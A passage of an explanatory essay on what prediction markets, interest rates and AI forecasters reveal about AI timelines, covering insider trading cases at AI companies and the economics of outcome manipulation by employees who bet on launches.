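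Suppose a trader puts the chance of such an AI at 20% and thinks that a dollar would be worth half as much to him if it came. A Yes contract gives him a 20% chance of a half-value dollar, worth 10 cents in today's terms. A dollar kept in cash is worth 90 cents to him, since it too loses half its value in one case out of five. The most he will pay for Yes is therefore

0.10 / 0.90 = 11 cents,

although he believes the chance is 20%. If he expected the dollar to be worthless, he would pay nothing at all, however certain he was that the AI was coming.

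Expecting money to be worth less after AGI pushes the price of Yes down, while the need to tie up money until a contract resolves pushes the price of an unlikely event up. An observer who sees a price of 15 cents can't easily tell which effect is at work. Traders who believe the probability is 10% might leave the price there because correcting it pays too little, and traders who believe it is 26% might pay no more than that because they expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them if Yes wins. The problem is much smaller for a contract on a benchmark score or a company's announcement, since a model could pass a test, or a company could claim AGI, without any change in what money is worth.

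### Interest rates as an alternative signal

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates should show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument starts from the idea that people who expect to have little use for money in 20 years should be less willing to save it now. Bonds avoid some of the problems with event contracts because an investor who expects such an AI can borrow cheaply and spend the money before it arrives.

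The argument uses a standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying before the money can be spent, and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. AI that speeds up growth raises g, and AI that threatens human survival raises ρ. Either way r goes up, because people would rather spend now and borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

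In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took ρ as 1% and σ as 1. The formula then gives a real interest rate of 3% if growth is 2% a year, and 31% if growth is 30%, a common definition of explosive growth. At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%, and it had been below zero in March of that year. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They added that if investors were wrong, somebody could make a great deal of money by betting on a rise in rates. They also called their model only one of several to weigh.

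A 30% growth rate that investors are sure of would be impossible to miss, but a modest probability of transformation has a much smaller effect on rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will have either killed them or made them so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The bond is then worth about 10% less to them, and its yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end, rises by

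−ln(1 − 0.10) / 30 = 0.35 percentage points.

The 30-year real rate moved by more than four times that amount between March and December 2022. If investors put the chance of transformative AI within a decade at 50%, the 30-year yield would rise by 2.3 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 6.9. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely within a decade, but much weaker evidence that they put the chance below 10%.

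Critics have questioned the theory as well. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. Ten times as much of today's food and furniture would leave people with little use for another dollar, but a new treatment that added healthy decades to life might make a future dollar more valuable, and people would then save for it. Others doubt that people who fear extinction spend more, since they may reasonably plan for the case in which humanity survives, as plans are useless otherwise. Against this, Chow and colleagues cite evidence about individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education, while people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is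 good evidence that life expectancy affects saving, but it comes from people facing their own deaths in an otherwise normal economy, which is different from a threat shared by everybody.

The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. Chow and colleagues anticipated this issue, arguing that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority's preferences would dominate interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, gets the opposite result from a model with different kinds of households. In his standard version, annual growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such a model, AI news can make owners of risky assets richer while the households that buy safe bonds expect to be worse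 off and therefore save more.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.10 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they checked whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI had moved earlier or later around each release. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the forecast date moved earlier, whereas under the simple theory yields should have risen.

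The pattern survived dropping up to three releases from the sample and controlling for other economic news. Its meaning is much less clear. Under a basic model of saving, it implies that the average release either made investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 points a year more slowly or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It could also mean that investors expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields moved in the opposite direction after releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

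Real interest rates have risen since 2020, as the theory predicts, but there is evidence against the idea that AI news drove the rise. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four daily estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, and added up its movements in three-day windows around AI releases. The natural rate rose by roughly 1 percentage point over the whole period but fell by between 0.23 and 0.35 points in the AI windows. They took their AI dates from the earlier research, so their result is not fully independent support for it.

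Investors seem to react to AI releases. But nobody can infer an AI timeline from the level of interest rates without knowing whether good AI news should push rates up or down.

### How accurate prices have been

Researchers can compare an event contract's price with its outcome. They usually test calibration, which means that about 70% of the contracts that traded at 70 cents should have paid out. A forecaster who gives every monthly contest the same base rate can be well calibrated but not very informative, so researchers often report the Brier score as well.

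Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, analysed more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry but significantly biased for distant events. Among these distant events, unlikely ones traded too high and likely ones too low, which is the bias towards 50% that would result from traders having to tie up their money. This gives reason to suspect that a 10-cent price on a distant AI milestone is too high, at least where the exchange pays no interest.

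Defenders of markets can point to elections. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, with national polls for the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market did better than the polls both well before the vote and on its eve. It could do so even if it was biased, because polls measure how people would vote at the time they are asked and could be further off. Elections also recur on fixed dates, so traders can study previous ones, but they have no previous arrival of AGI to study.

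The largest recent study of the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, is the essay in Asterisk (2026). Its author collected about 194,000 markets from the start of 2024 to 8 March 2026. He removed sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other categories he considered useless to the public, then used software to sort the remaining 13,500. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets. For the 5,703 that had settled, he compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the results.

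About a quarter of the markets in the sample lasted at least 90 days, and among these, the ones with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, he found no statistically significant link between volume and accuracy. He suggests that popular short markets may attract poorly informed traders faster than experts, or that a few people may account for much of the volume. The accuracy of the useful markets improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

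This doesn't show that markets beat other methods. Kalshi and Polymarket had too few questions in common with Manifold and Metaculus for a proper comparison, and the essay concludes that the exchanges haven't demonstrated any advantage. Its author now runs FutureSearch, which offers AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of markets. The sample also depends on what he counts as useful. Still, he tested a claim that features heavily in the exchanges' advertising, and the results were mixed.

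He is more critical of AI markets, which he considers too low in quality to help a company choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. The contracts cover very short periods and settle on Arena, which he says AI experts don't regard as credible. He is criticizing the questions, and the prices may still be accurate for what they measure. But the long-dated AI contracts haven't settled yet, so nobody can check their calibration.

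Kalshi's early health markets suggest that prices can be poor forecasts when a serious question attracts little money. In 2021 the exchange ran weekly contracts on vaccinations and COVID-19 cases, and traders put an average of $8,000 into each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, a contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December traded at 3%, but it settled Yes.

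### What the AGI dates refer to

Even an accurate price is only as useful as the contract's wording, and forecasts of AGI show how far apart different wordings can be.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | An AI can do any intellectual task a person can | Early 2025 | 47% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes tests that include broad knowledge, coding and robotics | Early 2025 | Median of about mid-2030 |
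| Metaculus, general AI | The same | July 2026 | Median of October 2032 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system meets the four conditions set in 2020 | July 2026 | Median of August 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

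The experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their date is about 18 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. Some of that gap must be real disagreement, since the Institute's panel and Metaculus users are different people. But the two questions also differ. The panel's question sets a very high bar in every office job, and the Metaculus question includes a robotics requirement that a purely intellectual machine would fail. In early 2025, robotics looked like one of the hardest conditions to meet. The Metaculus date would have been too late for anyone who wanted to know when AI could do the work of a remote employee, because it depended partly on progress in hardware.

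Between early 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for AGI moved more than two years later, although AI scores on many tests rose quickly. Some of the delay is automatic. A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, will move her median one year later for every year that passes without it, even if she learns nothing else. About a year and a half passed between the two forecasts, so this effect alone could account for most of the change. The rest might reflect disappointing news, slow progress in robotics or a change in who was forecasting.

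Metaculus forecasts that define advanced AI differently can move in different directions after the same event. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the model releases after which the forecast date for general AI had moved later. They found signs that other forecasts, including one on whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, had moved slightly in the opposite direction on average.

The price of a contract on a company's announcement depends partly on the company's motives for making one. In early 2025 Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27%, and Kalshi traders put it at 24%. Manifold users gave only a 14% chance that any developer would achieve AGI by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because the platforms have different users and only two of them use real money, but the gap would make sense if traders thought OpenAI might claim AGI without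 having it. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025, but that doesn't show the prices were wrong, because they already implied that an announcement was unlikely.

### Whether AI forecasters now do the job better

Several companies have built AI forecasters that can estimate a probability without waiting for an exchange to list the question. These are usually standard language models with extra software that searches for evidence and combines several estimates. Cassi AI's system, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent articles and filters them for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model produces the final probability.

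The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasting systems with human superforecasters. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, and these questions often require judgment about one-off events. The Institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how the same people would do on later questions.

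Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of human superforecasters, has pressed that objection. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complained that the people and the machines had answered completely different questions, two years apart. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but he is right that a direct contest would be more convincing. In one such contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th out of 551 in the summer of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In the spring 2026 contest, a system from the start-up Preseen came third, behind two humans. Partway through the following summer contest, the same system was in 40th place, so luck evidently plays a large part.

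The evidence on AI timelines is thinner than these results suggest. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Matching superforecasters is also a weak recommendation on this subject, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. It also reports that two AI forecasters, when asked, put the chance of an American-Chinese treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. The writer hadn't given up hope, partly because he doubted that the AI forecasters were good at such an unusual question.

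AI forecasters have practical advantages over a contract. A user can ask about the capability she has in mind without writing a rule that hostile traders can't exploit, and nobody has to tie up money until the question resolves. The blog's author paid $8 and waited five minutes for an estimate of whether a project to prevent colds would halve their number by 2040. The estimate was 7%, while another company's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. But forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and a system that searches the web may just repeat the market price or the Metaculus median.

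The two methods are also starting to merge. One founder told the same author that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that he couldn't repeat it because his system had already taken the easy profits and now faced competition from similar ones. He has a product to promote, but if his account is broadly true, prices on quick-settling contracts already reflect a good deal of machine forecasting. There is much less reason to expect the same of a contract on 2032, because even a fast trader has to wait for it to settle.

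### The case for short-dated questions

Most of the objections to reading timelines from prices weaken as the deadline approaches. With a year to go and bonds paying 4%, the range of prices in which a trader would rather hold the bond is about 4 cents wide, compared with 21 cents at six years. Winners can expect to spend their money in a world much like the present one. Forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and those who keep losing either learn or run out of money. Page and Clemen found prices reasonably well calibrated near expiry, and forecasters predicted AI benchmark results for 2025 fairly well.

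A defender of markets could therefore propose contracts on nearer milestones instead of on AGI itself. Suppose an exchange lists contracts on the best score that any model will reach on a hard mathematics test by next December. Yes trades at 70 cents for a threshold of 60% and at 40 cents for a threshold of 80%. Together the prices imply a 30% chance that the best score will fall between the two. With a few more thresholds, the prices would give a range of likely outcomes that a reader could compare with the actual result at the end of the year. If AI beats the market's central estimate three years running, she has a good reason to distrust slow timelines, even though none of the contracts was about AGI.

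Anyone using market prices to forecast AI in 2035 still has to decide what test scores imply about it. Prices on next year's tests can indicate the pace of progress, but not whether a model that passes them could run a laboratory. They also have to predict scores better than a line drawn through past results. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which markets improved on a simple model of cinema takings by only 6%, and suggests that this may be respectable given how much the simple model could already predict from the number of screens and search traffic. In AI, a market would be useful mainly when the trend is about to break, and its price would reflect the break only after somebody had noticed it coming.

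In contracts that last only a few days, people who already know the result may have a decisive advantage, and a price that moves on their knowledge gives the public little warning. Asterisk found that more trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more. Contracts of three months to a year therefore look the most promising, because they are long enough for informed traders to find them and short enough that traders lose little by waiting. The best-documented AI trading is in contracts that settle every month based on Arena's leaderboard.

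## Trading on inside knowledge of AI laboratories

The people who know most about the next AI release or test result usually work for the company responsible for it. If they bet on it, they would be using inside information, which is non-public knowledge that a trader has through a job or a duty of confidence.

### Why some people want insiders to trade

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended trading on inside knowledge. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, he told Axios in 2025 that he liked his exchange's "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model by Friday trades at 40 cents, an employee who knows that the launch is planned for Thursday can expect to profit by buying at almost any price below a dollar. Her purchases push the price up, so the public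 learns something the company hasn't announced. If a company hinted at a breakthrough that its engineers knew had failed, the engineers could bet against it and push the price down.

How much the public learns depends on how much money the insider has. Suppose she is 95% sure of the launch and has $10,000, while the other traders have $50,000 between them and put the chance at 40%. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, the price would be the average of their beliefs weighted by money, which is 49 cents. An observer would see the price rise by nine cents without knowing why. The insider also makes more money if nobody works out what she knows, so she has a reason to buy quietly.

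Early knowledge of a release date is not very useful to the public, who will find out within days anyway, but early knowledge of a capability could be far more useful. If an engineer knew that an unreleased model had passed a hard mathematics test, and the company planned to withhold the result for six months, her trades could give outsiders months of warning. But a contract that requires a published score pays her only if the company publishes one before the deadline. She would have to know the company's plans as well as the model's ability, and the price would reflect both.

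### Why employers and other traders object

A company that shares its plans with staff relies on them to keep those plans confidential. If any employee could profit by betting on the plans, the company would have to share them with fewer people, which would make ordinary work harder. Insiders' bets can also reveal plans to rivals by moving the market price. A laboratory that saw the odds of a competitor's launch jump to 90% could bring forward its own announcement.

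Insiders' profits also come from other traders, who may respond by leaving or by demanding better prices. Consider a professional trader who offers to buy and sell Yes contracts on a launch that he thinks has a 40% chance of happening. If nobody knows more than he does, he can trade at about 40 cents in both directions. Now suppose that one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and that the other nine are equally likely to be purchases or sales. He would then receive a purchase 55% of the time if the launch was coming and 45% of the time if it wasn't. After a purchase, the chance of a launch is

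(0.40 × 0.55) / (0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45) = 45%.

To avoid losing money on average, he therefore has to charge 45 cents for Yes and pay no more than 35. If three orders in ten came from insiders, he would have to charge 55 cents and pay no more than 26. An outsider who had studied the company's past launches and put the chance at 50% would buy at 45 cents but not at 55, so her research would no longer affect the price. Insiders may make a price more accurate just before the event but less accurate in the months before it, when a forecast is more useful.

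Betting also gives employees a motive to delay publishing results. A researcher with a surprising test result would make more money if he bought contracts before publishing it. He might ask for another week of checks while he built up his position, and colleagues would have trouble telling this from caution. Some employees could even alter the launch date or the result itself.

For release dates, the objections to insider trading seem stronger than the case for it, because the public gains a few days' notice at most. The two sides are closer when a company is hiding dangerous capabilities. Even then, the public can't tell from a trader's purchases what the model does, so an employee who wanted to warn people would do better to tell a regulator or a journalist.

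The exchanges have moved towards the critics' position. Gizmodo reports that in February 2026 Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, and declared that "we ban insider trading". Polymarket also says it prohibits the practice, and it has rewritten its rules.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed one employee over prediction-market trading. WIRED made the case public in February 2026, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff earlier in the year that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether they concerned a launch date, a test result or something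 else.

WIRED published an analysis of Polymarket trades by Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what an account, or wallet, has bought but not who owns it. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet. Far fewer than 60 people could be involved, because one person can open several wallets.

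The most striking group of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, said that so many new accounts making the same bet raised "a real question about whether the secret is getting out". An investigator would need to know how many new wallets had made similar bets and lost, because if 65 had spread their bets evenly over five possible launch dates, 13 would have been right by luck. Rumours also attract new bettors shortly before a launch. The timing and the sums justify an investigation, but they don't identify anyone or show what the buyers knew.

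An older case is weaker evidence of insider trading. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never bet from that wallet again. But news organisations had reported before the bet that the board was discussing his return, so the bettor could have made the trade without inside knowledge.

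In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, described a handful of Polymarket accounts that had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The site reported suspicions that such traders had private information about technology companies, perhaps because they worked there. OpenAI has not publicly connected the employee it dismissed with these accounts or with the wallets that Unusual Whales flagged.

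### The charges against a Google engineer

The largest case is in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where the U.S. Attorney's Office made public its charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, on 27 May 2026. Its announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, lists one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC brought a parallel civil suit.

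The bets were on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of the people and subjects that stood out in that year's searches, and did not involve AI. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the results in an internal tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner, then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. They say that between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he risked about $2.75 million and made a profit of about $1.2 million.

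Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes the individual bets from the complaint. The three largest that he lists were all bets that a particular person would not be the most searched of the year:

| Bet on No | Amount staked | Average price of No | Profit implied by that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori | $937,688 | 85 cents | About $165,000 |
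| Pope Leo XIV | $613,587 | 56 cents | About $482,000 |
| Donald Trump | $509,149 | 90 cents | About $57,000 |

All three bets won because the singer D4vd came first. Together they would account for about $700,000 of the alleged profit. The complaint describes the roughly 25 outcomes he bet on as ones the market treated as unlikely, but traders already favoured No in each of these three. Someone who knows the winner of a contest with many candidates can make most of his money by betting against the favourites. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* puts his successful bet that D4vd would make the list at only hundreds of dollars.

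The timing of the trades may be better evidence than the profit, because luck could explain a $1.2 million win but is unlikely to explain bets that changed with a confidential ranking. According to the Associated Press account in WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, Spagnuolo first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, then placed new bets after Google's internal data showed D4vd in the lead. Prosecutors still have to prove that this happened.

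On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. In the motion, he doesn't outright deny using Google's information, according to a WIRED summary quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling outside American commodities law, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The motion appears to be undecided. In October, a judge in the same court refused to dismiss similar charges against an American soldier, but left for trial the question of whether the soldier's contracts fell under commodities law, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

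Suspicious trading patterns led to a suspect in this case, but investigators needed other evidence to name him. Edelstein (2026) recalls in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that people were already asking in December 2025 whether AlphaRaccoon worked at Google. The charges came more than five months later, after the FBI had traced cryptocurrency payments from the account.

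So far, no court has found that anyone traded on an AI company's secrets. The only confirmed breach at an AI laboratory is the one OpenAI says it found itself. The other OpenAI cases rest on trading patterns and mostly concern when a product would be released. None of the publicly described cases clearly involves a trader who knew a model had gained a new ability.

An employee could use both kinds of knowledge to bet on the monthly Arena contracts. She might know that her company's next model had done well in private testing on Arena and would appear on the public leaderboard before the end of the month. Either fact would help her, and knowing both would make the bet much safer. These contracts have also attracted far more money than the four GPT-5.2 accounts made, so the temptation is greater.

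### What companies tell their staff

For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public-relations firms and hedge funds, and found that few had explicit rules for this kind of betting. OpenAI was an exception. Before it dismissed the employee, it had updated its policy to ban the use of confidential information on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi. United Airlines relied on a general rule against using one's position for personal gain.

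A general rule may be enough to justify a dismissal, but employees may not realise how much it covers. Staff at listed companies learn not to trade shares before an earnings announcement, but traders on Polymarket were betting large sums on a list of popular searches that would hardly affect Google's share price. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, makes a similar point about the range of business information the case covers. At an AI laboratory, such information could include a launch date, a model's name or a score on a public test.

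Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all employees, and that betting on what he found there was a serious breach of its policies. A laboratory could hide launch plans from most of its staff, but the people who write the documentation and prepare the servers need to know them to do their jobs.

A stricter employer could forbid all bets on AI contracts. This rule would be easier to apply because the company wouldn't have to prove what an employee knew when she placed a bet. But it would also stop AI researchers from trading on their general understanding of the field, which a public market needs. Employers also can't easily see who owns a Polymarket wallet. Polymarket's chief legal officer, Olivia Chalos, says in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) that trading on the site is traceable, but tracing AlphaRaccoon took a federal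 investigation.

### Markets inside a company

A company can run an internal market where employees bet on its plans and are allowed to use confidential knowledge. The company provides play money and prizes, so no outsider loses by trading against employees. Managers may learn that a project is late from people who would hesitate to say so in a meeting.

The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic-materials company. These markets had few traders and weak rewards, and some participants had reasons to want a particular answer. Even so, they improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Because this measure squares each miss, as the Brier score does, even that best result makes the typical miss only about 13% smaller, though this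 is still a useful gain for a company planning production.

The main bias was optimism at Google, where traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. An earlier study of Google's market by the same two economists and Justin Wolfers found that new employees were more optimistic than others, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar trades, so there were fewer independent opinions than traders. The biases generally shrank over time, as experienced and successful traders bet against them.

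An AI laboratory might see the same optimism about its own models. It could have staff trade on whether a model in training will pass a given test by March, then compare the prices with the results and correct for any consistent bias. No AI laboratory appears to have said publicly that it runs such a market on its models' capabilities. One might exist in private, and a laboratory would have good reason to keep the prices secret, because if every employee could see a 95% chance of a launch on Thursday, any of them could use that figure to bet on Polymarket.

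## Bets that reward changing the outcome

An employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can profit by betting on that date. If she can also postpone the launch, she can bet against Thursday and then delay it. This is outcome manipulation, which means changing the event, or the source that reports it, to win a bet.

An insider who only trades on what she knows doesn't change the launch date, and she usually moves the price closer to the truth. Price manipulation doesn't change the date either, but it moves the price away from what traders believe. For example, an investor in the company might buy thousands of Yes contracts at inflated prices so that newspapers report a launch as likely. He expects to lose money on the contracts, so he needs a reason outside the market to buy them. Someone who manipulates the outcome doesn't need one, because he can profit from the bet itself.

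### When interference pays

Suppose a trader buys N Yes contracts at a price p that equals the true chance of the event. If she does nothing more, they will pay Np on average, which is what she spent. If she raises the chance to p′, they will pay Np′. Interference that costs her c is therefore worthwhile when

N(p′ − p) > c.

Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and pays $1 if an AI system passes a certain test by June. A trader could raise the chance of a pass from 20% to 70% by spending $50,000 on extra engineering. Each contract would then be worth 50 cents more on average, so she would need more than 100,000 of them to expect a profit. With exactly 100,000, she would spend $20,000 on contracts and $50,000 on engineering, and expect $70,000 back.

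Her own orders would push the price up, though. If she paid an average of 35 cents, she would need about 143,000 contracts, which would cost $50,000 instead of $20,000, and she would still have a 30% chance of losing it all. A 10% chance of a $200,000 fine would also add $20,000 to c, raising the number of contracts she needs at 20 cents from 100,000 to 140,000.

Once a researcher holds contracts, the price she paid no longer affects her decision about whether to interfere. Even if she bought 150,000 contracts with no thought of interfering, she gains the same 50 cents on each by raising the chance of a payout from 20% to 70%. An exchange that looks only for suspicious purchases would miss her because she bought innocently.

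"No" contracts, which pay out if a milestone is missed, reward delay and sabotage in the same way. Suppose traders think a launch by Friday is 90% likely, so a "No" contract that pays $1 costs 10 cents. An engineer buys 20,000 of them for $2,000. If he can raise the chance of a missed deadline from 10% to 60%, he adds $10,000 to his expected payout. He might only have to report a fault that takes two days to check, whereas bringing a launch forward would require finishing the software. The product would still ship on Monday, and few people would suspect sabotage.

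For most technical milestones, then, c is much lower on the No side. A saboteur's gain is limited when failure already looks likely. If No costs 95 cents, he can make at most 5 cents on each contract.

### What economic models predict

Economists have studied these incentives inside companies, where the people betting on a project may also work on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time and who can also put effort into helping or hindering it. Employees who think the price is too low buy Yes and then help, while those who think it is too high buy No and then hinder. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

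In the model, a trader pushes harder the further his belief is from the price, so the two sides' efforts don't cancel exactly. Suppose one trader believes the chance of success is 50% and another, equally cautious about risk, believes it is 10%. The model's price is the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. That gives odds of 1 to 3, or a price of 25 cents. The optimist is 25 points from the price and the pessimist only 15, so the optimist works harder and the project becomes more likely to finish. If the project already looked likely to succeed, the pessimist would push harder. With two such traders, the market moves the chance of success towards 50%, but never past it.

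A manager who opened this market to learn about the project would therefore also change the project. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not try to measure the effect's size in practice. In their model, every trader can influence the outcome, and they all know this. In a public market on an AI launch, the laboratory's staff could influence the date but most of the people betting against them could not, so there might be very little to offset the staff's influence.

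People who decide an outcome together may do better by cooperating. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two such people, Alice and Bob, who each have some private information. Alice trades first with an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices and takes the other side of each trade. Bob may or may not trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

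When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice sets the price at her real estimate of the average vote, and outsiders can learn from it. When he is likely enough to trade, they collude. Under one common pricing rule, Alice moves the price from 50 cents to 75, and Bob moves it to a dollar. Both vote 1, and Bob does so regardless of his private information. Alice takes three-quarters of the profit. She stops at 75 cents because, above that price, Bob would make more by voting against her. If Alice is 75% sure that Bob's honest vote would be 1, they collude whenever the chance of his trading is above about 5%.

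Bob's final price is a perfect forecast because he already knows how both of them will vote. A good calibration record therefore can't rule out manipulation, and a manipulated market may even have a better record than an honest one.

A fuller version of Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* compares its model with Augur, a betting platform whose users report the results of contracts they can also bet on. The token holders who settle disputes on Polymarket have a similar conflict of interest. Members of an expert panel that ruled on whether a system was AGI would have one too if they were allowed to trade.

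A sponsor can reward forecasters in ways that never favour sabotage, but doing so is expensive. Suppose a company pays each employee $100, less $100 times her Brier score, for forecasting whether a product will launch on time. An employee who reports a 20% chance gets $36 for an on-time launch and $96 for a late one, so she gains $60 from a delay. The company could add a $100 bonus for every forecaster if the launch is on time. She would get $136 for an on-time launch and $96 for a late one, and even a colleague who reported 0% would gain nothing from a delay. Honest forecasts would still pay best, because the bonus doesn't depend on what anyone forecasts.

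The sponsor has to pay the bonus to everyone who might interfere, so the cost rises with the number of forecasters. An ordinary subsidised market, by contrast, can cap the sponsor's loss however many people trade. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) proved more generally that, in the worst case, any mechanism that never rewards harm to the sponsor costs a multiple of what an ordinary one does, and that this multiple grows in proportion to the number of participants. They found a similar overpayment when the designer is unsure what the sponsor wants, or when participants can take only certain actions.

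A public exchange can't use this remedy, because it has no sponsor to pay the bonuses. Every Yes contract has a No contract on the other side, so somebody gains whatever the outcome. People also disagree about which outcome is harmful. A laboratory may want its model to pass a test by June, while a campaigner for slower AI development would prefer it to fail.

### Moving the price without touching the event

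Someone might manipulate an AI market's price to influence a decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, studied traders who have a stake in a decision that depends on the market's forecast. A start-up looking for investors might want its model to be the favourite for first place on a leaderboard. A campaigner might want a high price on AGI by 2030 to persuade legislators that the matter is urgent.

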